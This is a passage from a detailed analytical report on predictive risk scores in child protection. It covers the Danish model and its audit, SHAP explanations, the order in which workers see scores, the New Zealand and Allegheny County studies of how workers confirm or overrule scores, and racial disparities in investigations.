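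The worker could see none of this. The annex states that workers got no detailed explanation, and TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Kort projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i Fokus*, which gives the project's status in January 2020, mentions access to the underlying data only in its plan for the later randomised trial. The effect of a sheet in this case is therefore an inference. The sheet would have shown the child's age as two, followed by eight zeros, with no line for neglect. Age would have made the largest contribution, and it lowered the estimate. A worker could have understood within seconds that the score of 1 meant "very young, and nothing on record here" and gave no reassurance about the suspected neglect. The published accounts do not describe the child's actual circumstances, so the sheet would have explained the disagreement without proving the worker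 right.

A sheet would have helped with a high score too. The same pilot included a 16-year-old, referred because of a crime, who scored 10. The formula gives a child of that age with such a referral and no history 0.204, a score of 9. If the tool treated both children alike and left the new referral out of the counts, the teenager's file must have contained something else, such as another referral or a preventive service in the past 180 days. The worker could not see from the score what it was. Age also mattered, since a ten-year-old with the same referral and no history would have scored 7.

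### Contributions from a more complex model

The later model has no table of weights, because the effect of one fact in XGBoost's decision trees can depend on several others. The researchers planned to calculate each fact's contribution to the score using SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations), which adapt a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players.

The method starts from a reference estimate and adds the child's actual values one at a time, noting how much each changes the estimate. Because the change can depend on which values have already been added, the method averages it over every possible order. In an invented example, the reference estimate is 1%. A past placement alone would raise it to 11%, a recent house move alone to 3%, and both together to 15%. If the placement is added first, it adds 10 percentage points and the move then adds 4. If the move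 is added first, it adds 2 and the placement then adds 12. The averages are 11 points for the placement and 3 for the move, which add up to the full rise of 14.

Each input's contribution depends on the reference it is measured against. SHAP values commonly start from the model's average estimate, but Villumsen and colleagues chose a median case. If this means a child with the middle value on every input, figures from Rosholm and colleagues suggest that the child would have an earlier referral but no preventive services and no removal. Of the referrals they studied, 66% concerned children with an earlier referral, 37% children who had received preventive services and 6.7% children whom the authorities had removed before.

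Using the median case as the reference has some advantages. The first model uses averages, so a child with no placement in the past five years gets a small deduction for it. With a median reference, having no placement would contribute nothing to the score, as most people would expect. But having no earlier referrals would still differ from the median case and could appear on the sheet as a reason for a low score, even for a child whom nobody has had the chance to report.

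Using the median as the reference also hides missing data in the ranked list if the software replaces missing values with the median. Each replaced value matches the reference exactly, so its contribution is zero and it drops out of the ranking. This is another reason to mark missing values in the full list.

The researchers planned to show the inputs that raised the estimate most and those that lowered it most. A short ranking like this can hide a factor that is spread across several inputs. Referrals in the past 90 days, the past year and the past two years are separate inputs but often reflect the same events, so each may contribute modestly and none may reach the top of the list. Adding their contributions together under "earlier referrals" would show their combined effect more accurately. The sheet should also avoid implying that an input with a large contribution causes harm, since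 the contribution shows only how the model arrived at its estimate. Villumsen and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence on how such explanations work in practice.

### Why contributions do not add up to a score

SHAP values explain the model's raw estimate. A later step produces the 1–10 score by comparing this estimate with those of other children of the same age, so workers would be wrong to read a contribution as points on that scale ("the placement added three").

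The comparison uses score bands of very different widths. In the 2021 version of the model, which predicts placement within a year, the cut-offs for ten-year-olds put an estimate of 0.6% at score 1, 2.6% at score 6, 6% at score 9 and anything above about 10.5% at score 10. Two extra percentage points could therefore raise a child's score from 1 to 6, but a child who went from 6% to 8% would stay at 9. In the invented example above, a ten-year-old with both the placement and the house move has an estimate of 15% and a score of 10. Removing the move would lower the estimate to 11% but leave the score unchanged, although the sheet would attribute 3 percentage points to the move.

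Age makes the mismatch worse. Rosholm and colleagues found that the child's age influenced the raw estimates more than any other input. The age-specific cut-offs then cancel much of that influence. A sheet could therefore list age as the main reason for a teenager's high estimate even though age does little to explain why the teenager scored 10 rather than 5, which would understandably confuse a parent.

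The agency could avoid the problem by using a reference case of the same age as the child. Age would then disappear from the list, and the other contributions would explain how this child differs from the children the score compares them with. The unit also matters, because software for XGBoost often reports SHAP values in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. The same change in log-odds can mean a large or small change in probability, depending on the starting point.

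For a worker who has found a mistake, a recalculated score is more useful than any input's contribution to the original score. If the sheet lists two placements and the child had one, the worker needs to know the score for one placement, which the software can calculate immediately. Sometimes the score will not change, and then nobody needs to spend the family's meeting arguing about the mistake, although the municipality should still correct its record.

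### When the record is thin

Villumsen and colleagues intend the model to work for any referral, including first referrals and those about newborns. They recognise that a score based on little information could be imprecise or misleading, and that using it might be unethical. They propose flagging such scores or, as Allegheny County already does, not calculating them, perhaps with a limit on how much data may be missing.

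A limit on missing data would not have flagged the two-year-old's record. If the zeros were accurate, the record was complete but almost useless for judging the concern at hand. An agency therefore needs a second test for records that have no gaps but contain no history.

Withholding the score for every child with no previous child protection involvement would be drastic, because these children accounted for 34% of referrals in the test data of Rosholm and colleagues. The evidence doesn't show that the scores are worse at ranking them. With caseworkers' data, the AUC was 85.9% for first-time children and 81.6% for children with previous involvement. The first figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 90.0%) because only 0.65% of first-time referrals led to removal within four months. The fuller register data raised the AUC for first-time children to 90.3%, a much larger gain than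 for the other children, which suggests that caseworkers' records lack useful information about families new to them.

A score that ranks families well overall can still fail a child like the two-year-old, because a low score on a first referral may reflect little more than the absence of a file. If a family with little recorded history gets a high score, something in the data must have raised it, and the sheet can show what. For these families, an agency could reasonably show high scores with a warning and replace low ones with a sentence such as "too little history to calculate a low-risk score". It should also withhold scores for families who have recently arrived from another municipality until it has their records. A flag alone gives weaker protection, because the worker still sees the score of 1.

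### The 2024 audit and the earlier age correction

Hansen and colleagues obtained the first model's formula and some of its documentation through a freedom of information request. The developers declined to share their code or evaluation results, and the auditors had no access to the training data, so they tested the formula on invented children and reviewed the method as far as they could. They concluded that the model was unsafe to use and recommended an independent audit of the new version before anyone tried it on pending cases.

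The age effect is the auditors' best-supported finding, since anyone can verify it from the formula. A child with no history scores 1 at birth and 8 at 17, and every child over 13 scores at least 6. They found no research showing that age itself increases the risk of maltreatment. They suggest that the model learned the pattern because Danish authorities receive more referrals about older children and place more of them outside the home, while young children may be unable to tell anyone about abuse.

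The auditors also report information leakage, meaning that information from the test data had influenced the training. The developers had standardised the inputs before separating the training and test sets, so the averages they used included test cases. This was an error, but probably a small one, because with about 120,000 referrals the averages would have been almost identical either way, and rescaling the inputs does not change the predictions of an ordinary linear regression. The auditors cite research in which comparable mistakes had large effects, but they could not measure the effect in this model. The developers also split the data by individual referral, so referrals about the same child could end up in both sets, a problem they avoided in the later model.

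Another criticism is that the developers reused their labels as inputs. The first model predicted new severe referrals, among other outcomes, and its inputs included types of referral that count as severe. The auditors call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predicting a later event from an earlier one of the same kind is not a mistake in itself, but the model then partly learns who gets reported repeatedly, which may differ from who is maltreated. The extent of the overlap is unclear because the audit lists crimes by the child among the severe types, whereas the 2021 annex lists crimes by the parents, and only the child's crimes are an input.

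According to the audit, a placement in the past year lowers the estimate, while a placement in the past five years raises it. These opposite signs have almost no effect, though they look absurd. A placement in the past year also falls within the past five, so both contributions apply, and together they raise the estimate by about 0.027.

The developers had dealt with the age effect, at least on paper, before the audit was published in June 2024, since their annex of March 2021 already contains the age-specific cut-offs. According to the audit, it is unknown whether the developers had taken any steps against age discrimination. The audit's finding about age applies to the first model's scores, not the later model's.

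The correction would have changed only some of the worked cases. Under age-specific cut-offs, the 17-year-old with no history would have fallen to the bottom of their age group, and the newborn with the substance-abuse referral would have ranked above newborns with no such concern. The two-year-old would still have scored 1, because eight zeros give the lowest estimate the formula can produce at that age. Only a model that took some account of neglect, or a rule against scoring empty records, could have prevented that result.

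### Errors that no sheet can show

The input sheet is best at catching errors that someone in the room can recognise. A parent may know that a listed placement belonged to a cousin, and a worker may know that two referrals describe the same incident. If the sheet also shows how much each input contributed to the score, workers can question the model's logic, since they don't need statistical training to ask why a baby's age should lower the risk score. But contributions can also raise false alarms. The negative weight for recent placements would look alarming if the sheet listed every input separately, but not if it grouped all placements together.

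The input sheet can be accurate even when the prediction is poor. The first model counted the start of a preventive service as a sign of maltreatment, but Hansen and colleagues note that the legal category of preventive services includes practical help for families and places in youth clubs. A family's score could therefore partly predict whether the municipality would offer such help, even if every value on the sheet were correct. If the sheet had a line stating what the score predicts, such as "placement outside the home within 12 months", readers could see that the model uses a proxy outcome, but not whether the proxy is good.

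Modellers elsewhere have faced the same limitation. *Using family network data in child protection services* acknowledges that its outcome reduces a child's complex circumstances to a yes-or-no variable, and that biases in reporting, decision-making and recording have already shaped the data. Its modellers left out earlier referrals to reduce the risk that past decisions about a family would reinforce themselves. A Danish worker who saw "earlier referrals: 4" could confirm the number, but not whether the referrals reflected danger to the child or a neighbour's grudge.

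A worker also cannot detect flawed validation from a single case. The developers published no analysis of how well the first model predicted its outcomes, and they did not compare its scores with other signs of harm, as they later did for the XGBoost model. The annex gives the first model's AUC as about 75%, but a worker could not have learned that figure, or judged whether it was sound, from a list of nine values. Checking it requires the training method, the test data and the results for many children, which is why the auditors asked for them.

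## When the worker should see the score

An input sheet can help a worker question a score, but by then the score may already have influenced the worker's view of the case. Whether the agency shows the score before the worker assesses the referral, after the worker has recorded an assessment, or during a team discussion affects how likely that is.

### Two kinds of anchor

The main worry about showing the score first is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. A worker who opens a referral about possible neglect and sees a score of 1 may dismiss an ambiguous detail, such as a child arriving at nursery in dirty clothes, as harmless. If the score is 10, the worker may see the same detail as part of a pattern. In both cases, the worker may believe the assessment is independent of the score.

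Workers are sometimes right to move their judgement towards a score. If the model counted four earlier referrals that the worker had overlooked, the worker has good reason to reconsider. An agency that keeps only the final decision cannot tell whether the worker corrected an oversight, anchored on the score, or would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Showing the score first can help a hurried worker choose which files to read closely. It can also help an office with more referrals than it can read in a day decide which to read first. Los Angeles County's flag can work this way, since a supervisor may see it before anyone has visited the family.

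In the second sequence, the worker records an assessment, the software locks it and shows the score, and the worker can then enter a revised assessment. If nothing else happened in between, the difference between the two assessments is a fair measure of the score's effect. Because the score has not influenced the first assessment, the agency can also use it to compare the worker's accuracy with the model's more cleanly. A supervisor can use it to find cases in which the worker's initial judgment differed greatly from the score, including those in which the worker later moved toward the score.

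But a recorded assessment is an anchor too, because people tend to stick to a decision they have written down. *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project* (Rea and Erasmus, 2017) acknowledges this about a New Zealand trial that used this sequence, and notes that workers who saw the score alongside the referral might have responded differently. Workers who see the score first may accept its mistakes, while those who see it second may ignore it when it is right, so an agency has to choose which error it would rather risk. The second error at least leaves a record, because the file shows that the worker saw a conflicting score and kept the original assessment.

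### The Danish pilot

The Danish pilot in Silkeborg and Hjørring used the second sequence. According to *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (2022), 13 social workers assessed 208 referrals. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter says the researchers told them to assess and handle each case as usual before opening the tool. The workers rated the child's risk, looked at the model's score on a green-to-red scale from 1 to 10, and then gave a final rating. Researchers interviewed the workers before, during and after the test. The municipalities saved nothing from it in their case files.

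The 2022 article concludes that seeing the score "only marginally changes" a worker's first assessment. Hansen and colleagues report that workers adjusted their rating in 21% of cases, which would be about 44 of the 208. They take the 21% figure from Clara Siboni Lund's study of the pilot's social workers in the Danish journal *Uden for nummer* (2019).

The two descriptions are compatible. If all 44 ratings moved by one point, the average change across the 208 referrals would be about 0.2 points. Even if they all moved by four points, the average would be less than one point. The audit does not break the 21% down by direction or size, so it is unclear whether the score mostly made workers more worried or less. It is also unclear how many workers changed their minds. With 16 referrals each, three workers who revised nearly every rating could account for almost all the changes.

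Hansen and colleagues interpret the 21% as a sign of some trust in the model. That is plausible, but the share of changed ratings is a poor measure of trust, because the other 79% must include cases in which the worker already agreed with the model and had nothing to revise.

The setting could have affected the result in either direction. The workers had finished with these families, so raising a rating from 4 to 8 might have meant admitting that they had taken a referral too lightly. But a revision had no consequences, which may have made it easier. The study also relied on workers following an instruction to give their first rating before opening the tool. If anyone opened it early, that worker's first rating was not independent of the score.

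In the interviews, workers said that when they get a referral, they ask whether the child is safe now and what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help. These questions depend on different facts, and workers cannot answer both with a single score. A forecast of placement mainly concerns the second question, so a Danish municipality could withhold the score until the worker has finished the 24-hour assessment.

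Rosholm, Bodilsen and Villumsen (2021), in *Ethical considerations in relation to ‘Focus on Notifications’*, write that the pilot led them to revise the screen considerably, including how much information it showed. They also list the main risks identified by an outside law firm. One was "de facto decisions", in which workers let the score decide although no rule tells them to. Having workers record their own assessment before seeing the score would be a natural safeguard. Yet TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter describes a plan for the second pilot in which workers would use the score in live cases, with children and parents, wherever they found it useful. The description mentions no requirement that workers record their own view first.

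### Measuring how far a worker moves

Researchers who study advice often calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (model's score − first rating)

A weight of 0 means the worker did not change their own score, and a weight of 1 means the worker adopted the model's score. The first two rows below come from the Danish pilot, and the others are invented.

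| Case | First rating | Model's score | Final rating | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-year-old, referred because of a crime | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Two-year-old, suspected neglect | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Worker one point below the model | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Worker overshoots the model | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Worker and model agree | 6 | 6 | 6 | Undefined |

Neither of the pilot's two weights shows whether the worker was right. The worker with the 16-year-old moved two-thirds of the way to a score that the child's age had helped to raise. The worker may have deferred too much, or seeing the 10 may have reminded the worker of something serious in the file. The worker with the two-year-old was probably wise to ignore a score that took no account of neglect, but the weight would still be 0 even if the child had been safe. Judging either decision would require independent evidence about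 the child, which a later placement would not provide.

The formula also assumes that workers use the scale as the model does, and in the pilot they did not. The model's scores are deciles, but according to Hansen and colleagues, about half of the workers' final ratings were 5, 6 or 7, and workers rarely used either end of the scale. A worker's 7 might therefore have meant much the same as the model's 9. If the worker left the 7 unchanged after seeing the 9, the formula would count the advice as ignored, even though the rating and the score already agreed. An agency could reduce this problem by asking workers for a decile too, meaning the tenth of referred children of the same age in which they would place the child.

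Mean weights can also mislead. A mean of 0.2 could come from a team in which everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the score each time, or from one in which workers copy the score in a fifth of cases and ignore it in the rest. The second team has a deference problem that the mean doesn't show. Small gaps between the worker and the model distort the mean too. When the two are one point apart, any change towards the score produces a weight of at least 1, so it makes sense to report cases with gaps of three points or more separately.

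### New Zealand's simulated contact centre

A larger and better controlled test took place in New Zealand over two weekends in June 2016. Child, Youth and Family, then the country's child protection agency, received reports on roughly 100,000 children a year, and social workers at its National Contact Centre decided which to pass on to local offices. Rea and Erasmus recruited 54 social workers, 42 of whom worked at the centre at the time, and paid them double wages to assess 27 invented cases assembled from real ones.

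The team showed workers the model's estimate on a coloured speedometer and called it a "Background Risk Indicator" so that the number would not dominate the decision. It gave the percentage of similar children who had gone on to have an intervention or another accepted report within two years, with bands for low (up to 30%), medium (30–60%) and high (above 60%). In an earlier session, the team had tried six designs on seven social workers. Seeing a probability and a rank together confused them, so the team dropped the rank. The Danish project showed the rank without the probability.

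The researchers randomly divided the workers into two groups of 27. Each worker first chose a response to every case, from no further action to an investigation within 24 hours. For 24 of the cases, workers in one group then saw the indicator and could revise their decisions, while those in the other group did not see it. The groups alternated, so each worker saw the indicator 12 times. Workers had to explain their choice whether they revised or kept their decision, so neither option was easier. The researchers used the remaining three cases to measure how readily each worker referred families in general.

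The researchers paired three levels of concern in the case with three levels of the indicator. In the table, the effect on referrals is the difference between the group that saw the indicator and the group that did not. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Concern in the case | Indicator | Decisions changed | Effect on referral rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | High | 6% | 0 |
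| Serious | Medium | 4% | 0 |
| Serious | Low | 2% | 0 |
| Possible | High | 24% | +13* |
| Possible | Medium | 10% | +7 |
| Possible | Low | 21% | −7 |
| Low | High | 19% | +26* |
| Low | Medium | 28% | +19* |
| Low | Low | 11% | −5 |

Workers changed 96 of 648 decisions, or almost 15%. About a quarter of the workers changed none, and 13% changed four or more. All but two of the changes went in the direction the researchers expected from the indicator. Workers under 40 made 2.5 changes on average, compared with 1.3 for older colleagues. Rea and Erasmus suggest that less experienced staff may be more receptive, although the trial showed this only for age, not for experience.

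High scores had more effect than low ones. Workers seem more willing to accept a warning than a reassurance, even after they have made up their own minds. None of the reductions in referrals was statistically significant, and the researchers warn that the tool could increase referrals overall. This matters for any agency that hopes a score will spare families unnecessary investigations.

The recorded first decisions also help check the trial's largest effect. When cases of low concern came with a high indicator, the referral rate was 26 points higher in the group that saw the indicator. But only 19% of those decisions changed, so the indicator could have raised the rate by at most 19 points. At least 7 points must come from differences between the groups that existed before anyone saw the indicator.

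Rea and Erasmus conclude that workers used the indicator safely. They had trained workers to refer very serious cases whatever the indicator showed, and they counted a decision as unsafe only if someone downgraded a 24-hour or 48-hour case to a response slower than seven days. Nobody did, but two workers moved a case from 24 hours to seven days, a change many people would not call small. The result shows that workers followed a clear rule on the day they learned it, but not that their decisions were correct, since the cases were composites with no true outcome.

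The indicator did not make workers more consistent either. They disagreed widely about the same case before seeing the indicator, and no less afterwards. This counts against the argument that giving workers the same score will lead them to the same decisions. If a quarter of workers ignore a score and others follow it often, showing it to everyone can replace one source of variation with another.

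New Zealand's 15% and Denmark's 21% measure different things. The New Zealand figure counts changes in what the agency would do, whereas a Danish worker who moved from 5 to 6 might have handled the family in the same way. A weight of advice can't be calculated for New Zealand because the indicator was a probability and the worker's answer was a type of response. In both studies, workers assessed the case before seeing the score, so neither study shows how much more the score would have influenced them if they had seen it at the start.

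### What the workers did with the score

All 54 workers joined focus groups afterwards. Many found the score most useful when they were undecided. Some treated a high score as a reason to reread the referral, which is probably the best use of a score that workers see after making their own judgment. One worker compared it to a safeguard against the complacency that comes from assessing cases every day.

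Others used the score in ways that should worry an agency. One worker had closed a case as a custody matter for the Family Court, then changed the decision after seeing a high indicator, although nothing in the referral supported the change. Rea and Erasmus describe this as going beyond the agency's own rules. Another worker downgraded a case after seeing a low indicator, partly because the local office was short of staff and would probably have closed it anyway. The low indicator made the worker more comfortable acting on that separate reason.

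Workers also responded differently to the same combination of facts and score. In one case, a mother had fallen asleep on the couch while her baby was alone in the car, and the score was low. One worker moved from a formal assessment to an offer of voluntary services. Another kept the formal assessment because they had read too much about babies dying in cars.

Several workers wanted to know which facts the indicator was based on. "You need to know what's driving that number," one said. Another objected that the indicator labelled a family "as being always at that 80 percent" even when things were improving. A worker who reads the file first is better placed to notice such an improvement than one who sees the score first.

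The most common positive comment in the survey, from 11 workers, was that the indicator had confirmed their decision. Comparing decisions before and after workers see the score cannot detect this effect, because the decision stays the same while the worker becomes surer of it. If the worker and the model are both wrong, that extra confidence could discourage the worker from calling a colleague. Asking workers how sure they are both times would take a few seconds and would show the change in confidence.

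### Introducing the score in a team

The New Zealand workers could not consult one another during the trial, and some remarked that they normally would. At the contact centre, a worker might debate a difficult case with two or more colleagues. Neither that trial nor the Danish pilot tested how a score affects such discussions.

A team could catch more of a model's mistakes than one worker, because one member may know the family and another may know that the municipality's records are patchy. This depends on the members forming their views separately. If a manager opens the meeting by reading out a score of 10, everyone starts from that number, and agreement among five people may be little more informative than one person's opinion. Seniority makes this worse, since a junior worker who doubts the score has to disagree with both the score and the manager.

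It would be safer for each member to write down a rating before the meeting, and for the team to discuss the facts and reach a provisional decision before anyone reveals the score. Douglas County's teams already decide provisionally before they see it, but a joint decision alone does not record who disagreed. If the score changes the outcome, the team should note which fact or argument persuaded them, not just that the score was high.

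### The cost in time

Recording a first assessment takes time that intake offices often lack. Rea and Erasmus measured referrals and urgency but not time, and the Danish randomised trial that would have measured processing time never took place. Danish municipalities received more than 130,000 referrals in 2019. If entering a first rating took one minute, the total would be roughly 2,200 hours a year, or 22 hours for an average municipality. Reconsidering a case after a conflicting score would take much longer, but the tool is meant to prompt that work. In a team, the total time rises with the number of people who write down a rating.

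The larger drawback is that workers can no longer use the score instead of reading the file. This will matter most in an office that bought the tool for speed, especially on its busiest days, when workers may type a 5 to unlock the score and assess the case afterwards. The agency would then have a record of independent judgements that nobody made. Asking workers for a short reason with the rating, such as "injury unexplained, mother cooperating", makes this harder and gives a supervisor something to check.

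Offices that need the score to sort their queue can still hide it from the worker who assesses the case. The software can put high-scoring referrals first without displaying the score, then reveal it once the worker has recorded an assessment. Workers will soon learn that referrals at the top of the list are high risk, so the software should mix some lower-scoring ones among them.

The agency could show the worker a short version of the input sheet at the start and hold back the score and the contributions until the worker has made a first assessment. Most of the values on the sheet come from files that the worker ought to consult anyway. The worker's assessment would then draw on the same recorded facts as the model's, and a missed referral would be less likely to explain a disagreement between the two.

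## How workers confirm or overrule a score

When a worker has read the file and still disagrees with the score, the worker may be mistaken, the score may be wrong, or the worker may be judging something different from what the score predicts. To overrule a score with good reason, a worker needs information that the model lacks, an understanding of what the model predicts, time to weigh that information against the score, the authority to decide, and some protection from blame if the case turns out badly. An agency can grant the authority in a policy, but the other conditions are harder to provide. Studies from Allegheny County show how workers manage when some of them are missing.

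### The software fault in Allegheny County

For roughly its first year and a half, Allegheny's tool had a fault that the county discovered only later. Database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family had a record, so the software calculated the score from an incomplete history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to show staff false scores about real children on purpose. They compared the score staff had seen with the score the model produced from corrected data. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the corrected score was. The researchers excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families with an open investigation,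 which left 11,802 referrals.

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When the corrected score put a referral in the "mandatory" range, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score was displayed, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

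Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They were more sceptical of referrals that the software displayed as "mandatory" by mistake, but still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all referrals displayed as "mandatory". At lower scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the fault using regression, in a second paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found a slight automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer despite contrary information, when closing the referral required a supervisor's approval.

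The corrected score is only a benchmark, because it too could be wrong about a child. The results of investigations give some independent support for the staff's choices. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. But investigators saw only the families that the hotline sent them, so these results don't cover children whom the hotline missed.

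The corrected scores may also make the workers' decisions look better than they were. These scores were calculated later with updated information about the adults in each case, and an investigation can change that information, for instance by identifying a different perpetrator. Some corrected scores could therefore be high partly because staff had investigated. The researchers think such changes had little effect.

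After the launch, staff investigated 71% of referrals with a corrected score in the mandatory range, up from 58% before. The rate was much the same for those referrals when the displayed score was low. A low score can hardly have prompted more investigations, so something else had probably changed, perhaps how closely staff read the records.

Staff could still read the intact family histories in those records, so they could work around the fault without noticing it. Their good decisions did not expose it. An input sheet would have listed the false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this might have helped workers find the fault, or might have led them to trust the list and skip the records.

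### Information the model does not have

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline in July 2021. In one case they describe, a high score seemed to depend on the record of a child's father. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overruled the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had given worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

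Workers also recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each report adds to the family's history and can raise the score, whether or not the child is in danger.

Case notes can preserve details that structured data lose. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared structured risk scores with caseworkers' notes and found that the scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about the families' risk. The notes are not a neutral standard either. According to the paper, caseworkers vary widely in their impressions of risk, and the race and gender of both worker and family can influence those impressions.

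Many of Allegheny's staff had learned to interpret notes and raw records before the tool existed. US caseworkers average less than two years' experience in their positions, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. A few years after a tool launches, then, an office may have few people left who have ever made decisions without a score.

The information a worker can add depends on the tool. *Making sense of decision support systems* (Jørgensen and Nissen, 2022) examines one that Copenhagen Municipality was developing in 2019 and 2020. It classifies a referral as urgent or not urgent from its text alone, without administrative data such as the child's age or earlier incidents. A Copenhagen worker who wanted to check the classification would therefore look first at the family's history, which is what Allegheny's model covers best.

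### What workers know about the model

The Copenhagen tool predicts whether social workers would judge a referral urgent, rather than whether a child will be placed. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 past referrals and social workers' decisions about whether each was urgent. A worker who overrules it therefore departs from what colleagues did with similar referrals.

*Decision support systems in child welfare services*, a Danish study based on documents and interviews with the tool's developers and consultants, concludes that the tool's calculations appear neutral but incorporate choices made by developers and social workers. The study recommends that the tool keep learning from workers' assessments. Workers would have to record these assessments before seeing the classification, or the model would learn partly from its own influence on them.

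Jørgensen and Nissen interviewed a senior manager, a digital consultant and data staff, so their interviews show how the people building the tool understood it, not how social workers did. The interviewees were motivated partly by faith in technology, but they also wanted efficiency, a return on the investment and better child welfare. Jørgensen and Nissen suggest that managers may come to expect social workers to understand the tool's output and account for it, as well as use it.

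Allegheny's workers would have struggled to meet that expectation. Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew little about how the tool worked, although some had used it for years. The county publishes detailed documentation but told staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers therefore experimented by making informal bets on a score before running the tool, or by running it with and without a particular relative to see the difference. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a study of transcripts of team discussions about 207 referrals, reports that staff in Douglas County also guessed scores before seeing them. One worker there guessed 8,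 learned that the score was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

Many of the workers' guesses about the inputs were right. Allegheny's workers believed that repeated referrals raised the score, which was generally true. They also believed that adding people to a referral raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it. Some thought the allegation made little difference, although the model had used the type of allegation since 2018. In Douglas County, a worker attributed a low score to a history with only one drink-driving charge, but the county's model did not use parents' criminal records.

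Workers rely on such beliefs when deciding whether to overrule a score, so a worker who thinks the model ignores the allegation may count it twice. Withholding details of the model from staff did not reliably prevent manipulation either. One Allegheny worker said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering data, for fear of raising the score unfairly.

The workers were clearer about what the score predicted, and several thought it had little to do with their job. Like Glaberson, they gave more weight to whether a child was safe today than to a forecast of removal. One pointed out that the agency's involvement increases the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove children.

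### Pressure to agree

A worker who spots a poor score may still agree with it because that feels safer. Allegheny's analytics team held monthly meetings that discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. The workers did not know of any official limit on overrides, but some felt that in certain months they had crossed an unspoken line. Some said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgement. One explained, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

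The paperwork also discouraged them. The county asked for a written reason for overriding the high-risk default, both to make staff reflect and to get feedback on the model. Workers found writing it tedious and rarely received a useful reply. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some workers stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. Overrides can therefore fall because staff have resigned themselves to the score, even if the model has not improved.

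Screeners also felt pressure from scores below the formal threshold. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough to trigger the default. The screener said, "I have to recommend it."

Supervisors also faced other pressures to close cases. Investigators complained about weak referrals that supervisors had accepted because of the default, and they could not see the scores behind those decisions. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 for a reason unrelated to the child, which was that the investigators already had enough to do. The decision may still have been right.

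The study shows that workers can have a formal right to override a score but feel unable to use it freely. Call screeners have less power than supervisors because they only recommend a decision. One told the researchers that they did not "have the power of saying something's not right". The study had only 13 participants, all from one office, so it cannot show how often staff agreed with a score against their own judgement.

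An agency can protect workers from blame and still ask them to give reasons for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. The agency can judge workers' reasons by what they knew at the time, not by what later happened to the child. It should also review some decisions that agree with the score, because agreeing will remain the safer choice for workers if managers examine only overrides.

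### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Overrides can also change which families the agency investigates. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny's actual decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating only children with a score of 15 or higher, and all of them. They reported that the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under this rule, but was 9 under the workers' decisions.

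In April 2022, the county sent the researchers corrected data. The table uses the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last two rows apply other cut-offs to the same counts.

| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, percentage points |
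|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or higher | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, 10 or higher | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Score alone, "mandatory" range only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The workers' gap is smaller than the gap at any of these cut-offs, so the main finding does not depend on choosing 15, although the size of the difference does. A cut-off of 15 would also have meant investigating about 59% of these children, whereas the workers investigated 47%.

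The corrected data do not fully support the title of the original article. The racial gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 with it, so the workers mostly kept it where it had been. Their discretion mattered because the score alone would have widened the gap. Fogliato and colleagues also found no significant change in disparities from the period before the tool. In Colorado, by contrast, the randomised trial in *Better Together?* found that access to a score reduced the racial gap among low-scoring children.

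Allegheny's workers did not simply overrule high scores for Black families. In the original data, they closed referrals for 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children whom the hypothetical rule would have investigated. They also investigated about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children whom it would have left alone. (The article's text gives different figures for this second pair, but they don't fit its own totals.)

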